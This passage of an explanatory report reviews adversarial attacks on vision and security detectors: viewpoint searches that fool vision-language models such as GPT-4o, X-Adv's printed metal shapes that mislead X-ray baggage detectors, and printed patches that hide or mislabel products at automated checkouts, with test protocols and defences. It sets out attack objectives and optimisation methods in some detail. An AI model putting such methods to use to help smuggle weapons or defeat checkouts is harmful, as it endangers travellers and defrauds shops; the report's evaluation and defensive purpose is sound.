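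Choosing between two labels is much easier than picking one product from thousands, and guessing alone would give 50% accuracy. The test also used a fixed set of pictures, and nobody searched for poses that Gemini itself would get wrong.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, searched for changes in an object's angle, position and size that make vision-language models fail. Their software needs only one photograph. It cuts out the object, estimates its 3D shape, then turns, moves and resizes it before pasting it back into the scene. A second network penalises pictures that look unnatural. The largest version of OpenCLIP labelled 96.4% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63.5% after random changes and to 18.7% at the worst setting found.

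OpenAI's GPT-4o was less affected. It answered 75.4% of questions about the original pictures correctly, 56.3% after random changes and 50.3% at the worst setting. But this was a transfer attack, meaning the search for the worst setting was guided by another model, so a search guided by GPT-4o itself could find views that lower its accuracy further.

Some of these losses probably come from the editing. Ruan, Liu and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses their software had found, producing 3,807 video frames. OpenCLIP had labelled the objects correctly in every natural picture and in none of the edited ones. It was right in 51.3% of the real frames. The poses therefore cause errors with real objects too, but only about half as many as the edited pictures suggest.

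For models released since then, the closest evidence comes from tests on altered flat pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models with 133 kinds and strengths of alteration, including blur, rotation and poor light. One model, Qwen3-VL-30B, answered 90.7% of questions about unaltered pictures correctly, and its accuracy fell by about 1.7 points on average across the alterations but by 29.4 points under the worst one. Flipping a picture top to bottom hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at their strongest setting. Although a flipped picture doesn't show a solid object from a new viewpoint, these results also show that a small average drop can include a very large drop for one kind of change.

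Other tests suggest that models can name a familiar object from an odd angle without being able to judge rotation in general. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models could identify one picture as a rotated copy of another. They did well with photographs but much worse with sketches. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 78.6% of the rotated copies of printed letters and 55.1% of those in one set of handwritten characters. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 54.4% over eight tasks about how far an object had turned. Neither test required models to name objects, so a poor score does not mean that a model would miss a gun. But the results are a reason to test unfamiliar items separately.

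The recognition gap between ordinary and unusual views has narrowed a great deal since 2019. The evidence doesn't show that the gap between the average and the worst view has closed, and searches in vision-language models found that it was still large.

### The average and the angle an attacker chooses

Suppose a tester divides the full circle around an object into twelve bins of 30° each and takes the same number of photographs in each. The system detects the object in 99.5% of the photographs in eleven bins and in 60% of those in the twelfth. The average detection rate is:

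$$\frac{11 \times 99.5\% + 60\%}{12} \approx 96.2\%$$

An object carried past at a random angle has less than a 4% chance of getting through, but the chance rises to 40% if the person carrying it knows the weak angle and can keep the object at that angle.

When bad angles are rare in use, twelve equal bins give them too much weight for estimating the rate of honest mistakes. A shop that wants to know how many customers its system will charge incorrectly should weight each angle by how often it occurs. If only one item in a hundred passes at the weak angle, the weighted average is 99.1%.

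But the attacker's chance is still 40%. Making the bad angle rarer in normal use improves the average but doesn't make the system any harder to fool, because the attacker chooses the angle. A checkpoint should therefore judge its system by the worst angle bin that a person could realistically use. A shop needs both the average and the worst-bin figure, because it loses money through honest errors as well as theft.

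An attacker also has to find the weak angle, but can search for it on a different model from the one the checkpoint uses. Dong and colleagues took the views they had found to fool ResNet-50 and tried them on nine other classifiers, which mislabelled between 60% and 90% of the pictures. Those were general-purpose classifiers trained on similar photographs, so a commercial weapon detector may share fewer of their weaknesses, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it does.

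An attacker has a harder time controlling the viewing angle if the object moves or more than one sensor sees it. A person walking past a camera shows it several sides, and some X-ray scanners take a second view from another direction. If any single view can raise an alarm, the attacker has to defeat all of them. The system also has more chances to raise a false alarm, so the tester has to measure the detection and false-alarm rates again for the combined system. Extra frames of a stationary bag add almost no information because they all show the same view.

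From some angles, nobody could identify the object. A knife seen exactly end-on, for example, may look like a small piece of metal. The test should still count this as a miss, even though the model isn't at fault, because the person carrying the knife gets through. Comparing the model with people helps to identify the remedy. If people can recognise the object in that view, more training may help, and if they can't, the site needs another camera or sensor. The comparison should also give people realistic viewing conditions, including a realistic amount of time. In the test by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time took two seconds per picture on average. When they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on unusual poses fell towards that of the image-only networks.

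### Running a physical sweep

Searching a 3D model is a good way to find suspicious angles, but a buyer needs results from real objects and the installed sensor. A physical sweep provides them:

1. Measure the range of horizontal angles, vertical angles, rotations and distances at which the sensor can see an item at the real site. Include awkward positions that people can reach, since school cameras have already failed to detect a real gun.
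2. Divide each range into bins, and combine them. Six horizontal angles, three vertical angles, four rotations and two distances give 144 bins.
3. Photograph every test item several times in every bin, at slightly different positions each time. Use the threshold that the site will use.
4. Do the same with harmless items, to get the false alarm rate in each bin.
5. Report the number of photographs and the number of errors for every bin, as well as the average.

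The small variations in the third step matter because results at fixed positions may not hold between those positions, as with Athalye and Sutskever's cat picture. The 8° to 10° changes that fooled Inception v3 suggest that even a 30° bin could contain a small range of angles where recognition fails undetected.

Much of the work can be automated. *Pose Augmentation* (2020) describes iLab-20M, a collection of toy vehicle pictures made by putting each toy on a turntable surrounded by 11 cameras. With eight turntable positions, five kinds of lighting and three focus settings, this gave 1,320 images of each toy against each background. A shop could do something similar for its products, though the cameras would need to match the height and distance of the one at the till.

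The lowest bin needs a second test, because one of many bins may do badly by chance. Suppose the true detection rate is 95% in all twelve bins, and the tester takes 20 independent photographs in each. There is about a 61% chance that at least one bin will score 85% or lower. Taking new photographs in the lowest bin shows whether the weakness is real. A perfect score needs caution too, because 20 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

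The way testers combine the bins can also hide the result that matters. *Objaverse* renders objects from 12 random orientations and reports two scores, the accuracy on a random view and the share of objects that the model recognises in at least one of the 12. The second score is a reasonable estimate of how well the model does on a good view, but a security tester needs to know the share of items that the system misses from at least one angle. Results for each kind of item matter too. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) sorted its results by viewpoint and by object, in a test where models had to mark which pixels belonged to each object. SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, deteriorated badly at extreme viewpoints overall but was among the most robust models on one kind of object.

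A sweep can also measure how well an adversarial patch works. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used one in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* to test patches meant to hide a person from a detector. They built the patches from superpixels, clusters of neighbouring pixels with a single colour, because fine detail blurs as the camera gets farther away.

Such tests are hard to repeat with real people, who shift their weight and hold a patch slightly differently each time. Bagley and colleagues instead used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. A flat screen in front of each cut-out displayed the patches one at a time in the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45° to either side and from up to 20° above and below. For each frame, they recorded the detector's highest score for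 a person, and they averaged these scores for each patch.

As baselines, they repeated the test with a black screen and with random noise. Even then, the detector's scores fell with distance.

At most distances and angles, the superpixel patches lowered the scores more than an older patch did. They only roughly followed the pattern Bagley and colleagues expected, which was to work best from straight on and weaken steadily towards the sides. Some patches still worked at steep angles, and their effect changed suddenly between some neighbouring distances. Testing only the front view, or only a few positions, could have led to the wrong conclusion about the patch or the detector.

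A buyer would need to change some parts of this protocol. An average score doesn't give a miss rate. If the detector scores a person at 0.9 in one frame and 0.3 in the next, the average is 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5 it misses the person in one of the two frames. Bagley and colleagues also reported distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle separately, which could hide a weakness that appears only when the camera is both high and far away. A screen also gives off its own light and has no printing errors, so the best patches need a second test on paper or cloth.

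They also tested the patches in the laboratory on detectors other than the one used to make them, but left out the results, writing that the transfer was "not good enough to be reported". Those results would have helped buyers see how much harder the attack becomes when the attacker does not have the vendor's model.

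## Metal objects that mislead X-ray baggage detectors

X-rays pass straight through a printed pattern, so an attacker who wants to mislead a baggage detector has to use shape instead. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference, was the first study to optimise physical objects against detectors of prohibited items. The researchers designed metal shapes by computer, printed them and scanned them in luggage alongside knives and scissors. The main results are dramatic, but they need more careful reading than most because the researchers attacked their own software.

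### What an X-ray image keeps

In a single material, an X-ray beam weakens according to this rule:

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\mu x}$$

Here *I*₀ is the intensity of the beam before it enters the material, *I* is the intensity after it leaves, and *x* is the material's thickness. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material's density, the atoms it contains and the energy of the beam. Each extra layer of equal thickness removes the same fraction of the remaining beam, so if one plate lets half the beam through, two identical plates let through a quarter.

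Printed colour is useless here because ink absorbs so little of the beam. Suppose the wall of a plastic case has a μ*x* of 0.1, which lets about 90% of the beam through. A layer of ink with a similar μ but a thousandth of the thickness has a μ*x* of about 0.0001 and lets 99.99% through. The scanner's reading is therefore almost the same with or without the ink, whatever pattern is printed.

When two items overlap, the beam crosses both and their effects multiply:

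$$I = I_0\, e^{-(\mu_1 x_1 + \mu_2 x_2)}$$

The order in which X-rays pass through items makes no difference to a flat image, so a knife on top of a laptop looks much the same as one underneath it. Overlapping items darken each other's shadows but, unlike in a photograph, rarely hide each other completely. The detector has to separate the parts of the shadow that belong to each item.

Thickness and material are hard to separate from one X-ray reading, because a thin piece of metal can absorb as much as a thick piece of plastic. Scanners therefore measure at two energies, since attenuation changes with energy differently in different materials. *Multi-view X-ray R-CNN* (2018) describes a checkpoint machine that works this way. Lines of sensors around the tunnel supply one dimension of the image, and the belt's movement supplies the other. Each view produces two greyscale images, which the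 software merges into one false-colour image. On the scanner that Liu and colleagues used, plastics and clothes appear orange, metals blue and mixtures green.

The colours in the image therefore indicate what an item is made of, and paint cannot change them. An attacker can still choose an object's outline, how its thickness varies and where it lies in the bag.

### Optimising a shape through a simulated scanner

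The makers of the 3D-printed turtle could improve its texture step by step because they could calculate how each change would affect the picture. Liu and colleagues needed the same link between a shape and its X-ray image. Manufacturers keep their image processing secret, and it varies between machines, so Liu and colleagues built an approximation. They scanned samples of known thickness, recorded the colours and fitted a curve for each material:

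$$g(d) = a\, e^{-b d} + q$$

Here *d* is the thickness at one point of the image, *g*(*d*) is the colour value, and *a*, *b* and *q* are constants fitted to the samples. The curve has the same form as the attenuation law, with extra constants for how the machine assigns colours. For the material of the printed objects, it accounted for more than 98% of the variation in saturation and brightness, and the hue did not change.

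The software represents each object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. It calculates the mesh's thickness at every pixel, converts thickness into colour and multiplies the result into a real bag image, following the overlap rule. Then it runs the detector, calculates the loss and moves the corners of the triangles in the direction that increases the loss. A penalty keeps neighbouring corners moving together so that the shape remains printable.

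Position needs a different method, because the candidate positions form a grid and there is no gradient to follow from one cell to the next. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which means learning from trial and reward. A small network looks at the bag image and proposes positions. It gets a higher reward when the detector's loss rises, plus a bonus for varied positions. Once this search has finished, the software optimises the shapes. The whole problem is:

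$$\max_{P,\,C}\; L\big(f(B \odot g(d_{P,C})),\, y\big)$$

*P* stands for the objects' shapes and *C* for their positions. *B* is the bag image, *d*<sub>P,C</sub> is the map of the objects' thickness, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. As before, *f* is the model, *y* the correct label and *L* the loss. Liu and colleagues also stopped the software from hiding the prohibited item behind metal, which would be ordinary concealment.

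This procedure assumes the attacker has a lot of information. The position search needs an X-ray image of the bag, and the simulations used each set of shapes for a group of only ten images, so the shapes suited the bags they were tested on. A real attacker would need either a scan of the packed bag or shapes that work in bags the software has never processed.

### What full access achieves

Liu and colleagues ran most of their simulations on OPIXray, a collection of 8,885 bag images containing five kinds of cutting tool. They attacked two general-purpose detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, and two with extra components for X-ray images, DOAM and LIM. The table gives each detector's mAP.

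| Detector | Clean bags | Unoptimised objects added | X-Adv objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23% | 61.46% | 19.20% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92% | 53.05% | 23.33% |
| DOAM | 74.02% | 67.79% | 23.05% |
| LIM | 73.07% | 66.44% | 22.46% |

In the control (middle column), unoptimised objects lowered the scores by 6 to 12 points, because any extra metal makes a bag harder to read. X-Adv objects lowered them by 42 to 53 points, so clutter alone explains only a small part of that drop.

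Much of the remaining effect comes from the objects' position. DOAM scored 51.64% with optimised shapes in a fixed layout, and adding the position search lowered that to 23.05%. An attacker who can make the right shape but can't keep it in the right place loses more than half of the advantage.

The attack was weaker on HiXray, a collection of airport scans with labels for items such as phones, chargers, liquids and laptops. DOAM's score fell from 63.43% to 38.96% there, but its score for laptops barely changed, from 97.14% to 95.49%. Liu and colleagues suggest that enough of a large item's image stays undisturbed for the detector to recognize it, which is less likely with a small blade.

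The objects also worked on detectors they were not designed for. Those made to fool DOAM reduced LIM to 40.00%, SSD to 36.46% and Faster R-CNN to 28.69%. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, as objects made for Faster R-CNN only reduced DOAM to 55.12%. But all four detectors used the same backbone network and the same kind of initial training on photographs, so they are likely to share weaknesses. A vendor's detector may have a different backbone and will certainly have different training data, and these experiments give no good estimate of how well the objects would transfer to it.

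The metal objects remained effective when the type of prohibited item changed. Objects optimised on HiXray, which has no knives, reduced a DOAM detector trained on OPIXray to 29.40%. Objects designed for knives lowered it only about six points further.

### Eighty scans of real luggage

For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed their shapes in metal and packed them with laptops, headphones and other belongings borrowed from staff and students. They scanned the luggage on a commercial machine of a type used at stations and airports, a different model from the one they had used to fit the simulator, and obtained 80 attack images. The table gives the mAP of three detectors under different conditions.

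| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.35% | 95.35% | 96.20% |
| Objects at the best positions found | 33.16% | 24.67% | 29.46% |
| After small shifts and rotations | 50.97% | 57.38% | 51.38% |
| Random placement in the case | 76.17% | 75.57% | 77.26% |

At the most effective positions, the printed objects lowered DOAM's score about as much as their simulated versions, which had reduced it to 30.28% on the same images. The simplified scanner was evidently good enough, even though the attackers did not know how the real machine processed its images.

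Small movements removed between 31% and 46% of the effect, and random placement removed nearly three-quarters. The remaining drop of 15 to 20 points may not be due to the optimised shapes, because the physical test had no control with unoptimised metal objects, and in the simulations such objects lowered detector performance by up to 12 points. An attacker whose optimised objects end up in random places may be little better off than someone carrying a few ordinary metal objects.

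An attacker can arrange a bag at home but has much less control over how it is scanned. The contents settle as the bag is carried, and it may go onto the belt at an angle or on its other side. The simulations assumed a fixed view from above, but tilting an object changes its outline and its thickness along the beam, the two properties the attacker optimised. The attacker also can't look at the screen, adjust the bag and try again. The result for small movements is therefore a better guide than the result for the best positions, though it may still overstate the attack's success.

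Later attacks may be less fragile, because Liu and colleagues optimised each shape only at its chosen positions, without averaging over random shifts and tilts. Athalye and colleagues showed that such averaging can produce a texture that keeps fooling a classifier as the viewpoint changes, and the simulated scanner would let an attacker apply the same method to a shape. It might not work as well, since a shape gives the attacker fewer things to adjust than a full-colour surface. Liu and colleagues did not test it, so their spread of scores measures only the fragility of their own attack.

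The sample is also small, with 80 images across four kinds of cutting tool, or about 20 of each if evenly divided. Results varied enormously between the four kinds. At the best positions, DOAM scored 66.33% for scissors and 3.46% for one type of knife. The overall pattern is convincing because it appears in all three detectors, but the exact figures are not reliable.

### Whose system did the attack fool?

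Liu and colleagues used a commercial X-ray scanner but could not use its recognition software, which the maker treats as a trade secret. They instead ran the scans through DOAM, LIM and Faster R-CNN detectors that they had trained on 4,537 images from the same type of machine. The claim in the paper's introduction that they "successfully attack a commercial X-ray security inspection system" is therefore only partly true.

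The experiment shows that the attack still works on images from a real scanner, which had been a serious open question. No one yet knows whether a vendor's software would have missed the same knives. It might do better because it was trained on far more bags, or it might share the weakness. Airport equipment also has to pass government certification, which these research detectors did not undergo.

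Liu and colleagues claim in their ethics statement that even commercial systems "can still be easily deceived", but they have no direct evidence for this. They are more cautious about the practical danger, noting that human inspectors still help to check luggage and that someone carrying a prohibited item would find it difficult to get through. They also reported their results to two providers of X-ray inspection services and to an airport user, and advised the airport to keep employing human inspectors.

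### A wrong label is not a missed knife

Even for the detectors that Liu and colleagues did test, the fall in mAP doesn't measure how many weapons would get through. Their main attack was designed to produce any wrong label. Every category in OPIXray is a cutting tool, so the attack counts as a success if the detector calls a folding knife a utility knife. At a checkpoint, that mistake would still set off the alarm, and an officer would open the bag.

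False boxes also lower a detector's average precision. Suppose five bags each contain a knife, and a detector finds all five with a confidence of 0.6. Its average precision is 100%. An attack then adds five false boxes with a confidence of 0.9 and leaves the correct boxes unchanged. Precision at the correct boxes becomes 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, so average precision drops to about 35%. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector still flags every knife, and the false boxes make a search of the luggage more likely.

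Liu and colleagues also tried an attack meant to make the detector treat the item as background, as a smuggler would want. They counted missed items on OPIXray for both versions, using DOAM with a confidence threshold of 0.8.

| Goal of the attack | mAP | Missed items |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 23.05% | 1,274 |
| Item treated as background | 38.82% | 1,632 |

The second attack hid 28% more items than the first, even though it lowered mAP much less. The first attack, which aimed for any wrong label, lowered mAP further because it produced many high-confidence false boxes, while the second produced few. Ranking the two by mAP would therefore wrongly identify the first as the greater threat to a checkpoint.

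The OPIXray test set has 1,776 images with roughly one prohibited item each. If the counts cover the whole set, the detector missed about 72% of the items under the first attack and 92% under the second. DOAM must have missed some of these items without any attack, because a threshold of 0.8 is strict and its performance on clean images was far from perfect. The paper does not report a matching count for clean bags, so the number of misses caused by the metal objects is unknown.

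Both counts also come from simulations. Liu and colleagues report only mAP for the 80 physical scans. They don't report how many more knives the detector missed because a printed object was in the bag, which is the figure a security manager would most want.

An attacker might instead want to cause false alarms. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues scanned 200 bags containing harmless metal brackets that look like guns or gun parts from some angles. They had not optimised the brackets against any model. Detectors that had raised false alarms on fewer than 0.4% of ordinary harmless images did so on 5% to 21% of the bags with brackets.

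The detector with the 5% false alarm rate found only 40.5% of the real weapons in the same test. A detector that struck a better balance found 81%, with a false alarm rate of 11.5%. It had found 99.87% of threats in images from the scanner it was trained on, but this test used a different manufacturer's scanner. The brackets can't explain the lower detection rate, because the bags with real weapons contained no brackets. The change of scanner or luggage may have hurt performance more than the decoys did.

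### Defences, and what they cost

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of training a more robust detector. The simpler one, data augmentation, adds random coloured patches to the training images so that the detector learns to ignore them. The other, adversarial training, trains the detector on X-Adv objects that differ from those in the test. The table gives mAP, rounded to whole numbers.

| Training | Simulated, clean | Simulated, attacked | Real scans, clean | Real scans, attacked |
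|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 23% | 91% | 33% |
| With random patches | 74% | 47% | 91% | 51% |
| With X-Adv objects | 73% | 53% | 91% | 59% |

The defences caused almost no loss of performance on clean bags, which is unusual and makes them easy to recommend. In the simulations, random patches alone recovered nearly half of the performance lost to the attacks, and the defender didn't need to know anything about the attacker's shapes. The adversarially trained detector used the SSD design, whose undefended version scored 19% under attack, so its improvement was even larger than it appears in the table. But the attacks still lowered the defended detectors' scores by between 20 and 40 points.

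Adversarial training protected detectors from X-Adv only when it used the right kind of example. Training against small changes to individual pixels, the standard textbook attack, gave little protection. A vendor who tells a buyer that its model has had "adversarial training" should therefore have to say which attacks the training covered.

The third defence is a separate classifier that looks for signs of an attack rather than for the knife, so that staff can open the bag. Liu and colleagues trained it on images with objects made by an older method and tested it on X-Adv. It classified only 57% to 63% of OPIXray images and 75% to 77% of HiXray images correctly, and they concluded that it failed to generalise.

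Their figures for the area under the curve suggest a more hopeful reading. This is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, and it was above 96% in every test. The classifier apparently ranked the images well, but its threshold for calling an image attacked was in the wrong place. A defender with some X-Adv scans could adjust that threshold, though the result would still need checking at a low false alarm rate.

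A harder test would be an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs new objects to get around it. Liu and colleagues don't report optimising new objects against the attack classifier, either alone or together with a hardened detector. Until somebody tries that, the improvements in the table are best read as protection against objects that weren't designed to get around the defence.

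### Would a second view or a CT scan stop it?

Liu and colleagues tested flat images from one direction. Adding a second view would make the attack harder. Seen from above, an object's height in the bag hardly matters, because the order of the layers doesn't affect the beam. Seen from the side, its height determines which items it overlaps. Its outline also changes, so a broad plate looks like a thin line. The attacker would need one shape and position that mislead the detector in both views.

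Additional views also help with ordinary detection. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes early work on baggage in which combining several views raised the detection rate from 50% to 80%, at a false alarm rate of 50%. That false alarm rate is too high for any checkpoint, and detectors have improved enormously since, but the comparison shows that a single view can leave out a lot of information.

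The benefit of a second view depends on how the software uses it. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LDXray, a collection of 146,997 pairs of images taken from above and from the side at transport hubs, and AENet, a system that uses both views. Adding the side view to seven existing detectors raised their mean average precision (mAP) by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from umbrellas, where one detector improved from 33.9% to 59.0%, but the test set contained only 196 umbrellas.

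The gain is narrow because AENet uses the side view only for three difficult categories. Results for the other nine are identical with and without it. Even for the three difficult categories, the side view mainly helps locate a possible item. The software then crops the matching part of the main image, and a specialised model identifies the item there. If an adversarial object has disturbed the main image, the model still has to rely on it. AENet therefore lacks the protection of a system in which either view can raise an alarm by itself.

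Tao and colleagues did not test adversarial objects. The LDXray dataset also could not be used to test whether such objects mislead weapon detection, because its 12 categories are everyday items such as phones, laptops, liquids, chargers and lighters, with no knives or guns.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes views from many angles and calculates how strongly each point inside the bag absorbs X-rays. This largely prevents the shadows of overlapping items from merging, although dense metal can cause streaks in the reconstruction. According to *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (Wang and Ismail, 2019), recognition software at the time looked for predefined signatures of threat materials. A piece of metal nearby doesn't change what an explosive is made of, so X-Adv's approach has no obvious way to defeat such a check.

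Finding a knife in a CT scan is a different task because many harmless things are made of the same material, so the software has to recognise the knife's shape. Neighbouring objects could still influence a neural network trained to do this. The geometry gives good reason to expect an attack to be harder, but it isn't experimental evidence.

Searches found no published attack of this kind on a two-view or CT system, and no independent replication of X-Adv. The lack of published attacks is only weak evidence that such systems are secure, because the experiment is difficult to run. Few researchers have access to a security scanner, and even fewer have access to its recognition software.

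### Newer detectors, tested on other problems

Research on baggage detectors has moved quickly since 2023, mostly towards recognising more kinds of item and coping with unfamiliar scanners. Like the AENet paper, the papers on three prominent systems from 2025 and 2026 report no test against physical adversarial objects in their main text.

Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) come closest to a test with an adversary in *STING-BEE*. They spent about 3,100 hours packing, scanning and labelling luggage for a collection of 46,642 images, and hid threats under increasing amounts of clutter. The threats included explosives and 3D-printed guns, which leave only a faint outline. They used the collection to train STING-BEE, a vision-language model that can answer an inspector's questions about a scan. The hidden threats represent a smuggler who packs cleverly but does not use a computer to search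 for a particular model's weak points.

On images from other scanners, STING-BEE placed a box with at least 50% overlap around only 8.7% of the items. Four conventional detectors trained on the same data as STING-BEE did so for 1.3% to 4.4%. Velayudhan and colleagues argue that inaccurate boxes matter less than the score suggests, because recognising any threat is enough to trigger a search. That is fair, but the model's mAP was also only 29.8% on a separate task of naming the threats in unfamiliar scans. A smuggler would not need a specially shaped object to evade a detector that makes this many errors on ordinary scans.

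Changing scanners sometimes does less harm to accuracy. Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on images from another's, and the best detectors scored 85% and 91% mAP. These detectors covered only guns and knives, while STING-BEE covered many more categories. A vendor's result on a new scanner therefore means little without the list of items it covers.

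In *OneFocus* (June 2026), Wen, Gao and colleagues released a rival vision-language model trained on 52,124 images of 28 kinds of item. On a test set from their own collection, it scored 32.2% mAP for locating items, compared with 20.5% for STING-BEE. On PIDray, an older collection with many deliberately hidden items, it scored 18.5%.

Wen and colleagues' most useful idea for defenders is a way to make training images of crowded bags. They add the attenuation of two X-ray images, because blending them like photographs gives the wrong brightness where items overlap. Adding 3,000 of these artificial images raised the model's accuracy on questions about scans from 64.7% to 72.8%. X-Adv uses the same physics to insert its shapes into a bag image. Wen and colleagues used the method only for prohibited items, but a developer could use it just as easily to place adversarial shapes in thousands of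 bag images for training or testing.

The most recent of the three, *CRaFT-XDet*, is a more conventional detector. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (November 2026) cite X-Adv and list adversarial changes among the weaknesses of existing systems. To address these weaknesses, they train the detector to rely on the item itself rather than on the background or the scanner's peculiarities. They group the training images by background and penalise the detector if its best settings differ from group to group. They also blur the training images, add noise and mask random parts of them.

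This could plausibly help against X-Adv, which works by changing what surrounds the prohibited item. But random noise isn't chosen to exploit a detector's weaknesses, and Hossain and colleagues report no results on adversarial objects. Their reported mAP is 93.9% on SIXray, the large collection of subway scans, and 88.5% on OPIXray without further training. The OPIXray score falls to 42.0% under the stricter measure that requires more accurate boxes.

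The 81.7% result on HiXray is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it matched HiXray's labels to SIXray's. Most of HiXray's categories are items such as laptops, phones and liquids, while SIXray's are weapons and tools, and a detector can't normally name kinds of item it never learned.

Hossain and colleagues give one result as counts of found and missed items, which X-Adv does not provide. When the detector only had to report whether something was a threat, it found 1,697 items, missed 110 and drew 521 false boxes. It therefore missed about 6% of threats with nobody trying to fool it. Repeating the test with adversarial objects in the bags would show how many more weapons the detector misses because of them.

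Liu and colleagues' XAD dataset has been public since 2023. It includes scans of 210 bags without adversarial objects and repeat scans of each bag at four levels of attack. DOAM's mAP falls from 91.74% on the clean bags to 27.50% at the highest level. A developer could use these images to run a first test of a new detector in an afternoon. A bad result would be a clear warning, but a good one would show only that the detector resists objects designed to fool a different model.

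## Printed patches at the automated checkout, and a defence tested in a shopping cart

A printed pattern that has almost no effect on an X-ray scanner can seriously disrupt an automatic checkout where a camera identifies products by the look of their packaging instead of by barcode. Since 2020, researchers have tested patches on product photographs, on shopping apps, in a mock shop and in a shopping cart. The patches often stopped a detector from recognising a product, but making the product pass as a particular cheaper one was usually much harder.

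### One patch for any product

Three years before X-Adv, some of the same researchers attacked checkout models with print. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, wanted a universal patch, meaning a single pattern that makes a model mislabel almost any product. Earlier patches tended to fail on kinds of product that their makers had not used in designing them. The software looks for the patch δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

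$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid x_\delta) - \max_{c \neq y} P(c \mid x_\delta)\big]$$

Here *x*<sub>δ</sub> is a picture of a product with the patch on it, *y* is the correct label, and *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. The difference is negative when some wrong label *c* has a higher probability than *y*. As in expectation over transformation, 𝔼 is an average over many pictures and random distortions.

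This kind of search can get stuck on a mediocre patch, so the starting pattern matters. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, the fine patterns on a surface, so Liu and colleagues built their starting pattern from textures. They collected 200 product pictures that the classifier had mislabelled or classified with low confidence, and blended the textures into one image. They adjusted the blend until the classifier spread its probability over many products, then kept the parts that most influenced the classifier's output. A patch that started from this texture cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.42%. With five other starting points, including a white square and random noise, accuracy stayed between 16% and 24%.

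The second bias is in what a classifier associates with each product. Liu and colleagues computed "prototypes", artificial images that give one product a much higher score than any other, and optimised the patch on these instead of photographs. With 1,000 images, prototypes reduced accuracy to 6.51% and photographs to 12.43%. Using 2,000 photographs removed this difference, so prototypes are convenient but not necessary. But they come from the model alone, so somebody who obtained a shop's model would need far fewer pictures of its products.

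The products came from the Retail Product Checkout dataset, which Wei, Cui and colleagues (2019) introduced in *RPC*. It contains 83,739 images of 200 products. According to the *RPC-Dataset Project Page*, 53,739 of these images show one product alone, and the other 30,000 show about 12 items together, as at a till. This split is realistic because a shop can photograph each product alone but can't photograph every combination customers might buy. Liu and colleagues attacked a classifier, but a shop would need a detector.

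The patch was nearly universal against that classifier. When Liu and colleagues made it with only 100 of the 200 products, it reduced accuracy on products they had left out to 7.23%, compared with 31.62% for the best of three older methods. It transferred unevenly to other models, with accuracy at 22.24% on ResNet-101, which is similar to the original target, and 73.72% on VGG-16, which has a different design. An older patch did just as well against VGG-16. The paper doesn't give these models' accuracy without a patch, so the size of the drop is unknown.

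Liu and colleagues also stuck printed patches on real products and submitted photographs of them to Taobao and JD, two of China's largest online shopping platforms. They took 80 photographs of four products from five angles and four distances. Without patches, Taobao recognised the product in every photograph and JD in 95%. With patches, the figures fell to 56.25% and 55%. One carton of milk was classified as "decorations". In another test, on 64 photographs of four products outside the RPC dataset, Taobao's accuracy was 65.63%.

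The researchers had no access to either company's model, so this was a transfer attack on commercial software, unlike X-Adv's test with luggage scans. The test was small, and Liu and colleagues don't report trying an ordinary sticker of the same size on the real products, though one might have caused some of the same errors. They counted any wrong label as a success, but labelling milk as "decorations" would not necessarily lower its price. Unlike a shopping app, which has to recognise almost anything, a checkout only has to recognise the shop's own stock.

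The study's numbers provide little evidence about any system on sale today, because its main target, ResNet-152, is a classifier design from 2015 and both companies have had six years to change their models. The idea of one sticker for many products is still worth testing.

### Hiding, creating and altering

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, studied the problem in a setting closer to a shop. They pointed a webcam at a shelf of real snacks and model fruit. They used an ordinary camera because, they write, unmanned shops are replacing depth and weight sensors with cameras to save money. They trained one YOLOv5 and one Faster R-CNN detector on 21 kinds of snack, and another pair on 10 kinds of fruit. All four detectors scored above 99% mAP without an attack.

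A hiding attack makes the detector miss a product. A creating attack makes it report a product that isn't there, and an altering attack makes it report a chosen wrong product in place of the real one. The main part of each loss is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{hide}} &= \max\big(o \cdot \max_c p_c\big)\\
L_{\text{create}} &= 1 - \max\big(o \cdot p_t\big)\\
L_{\text{alter}} &= \max_{c \neq t} p_c + 2\,(1 - p_t)
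\end{aligned}
$$

Here *o* is the detector's score for whether a box contains any object, *p*<sub>c</sub> is its score for label *c*, and *t* is the label the attacker wants. The software adjusts the patch to reduce the loss. The hiding loss falls when the strongest detection weakens, whatever its label. The creating loss falls when the detector reports a confident box with the wanted label. The altering loss falls when the wanted label's score rises and all the other labels' scores drop, and it does not push *o* up or down, so that the box stays in place.

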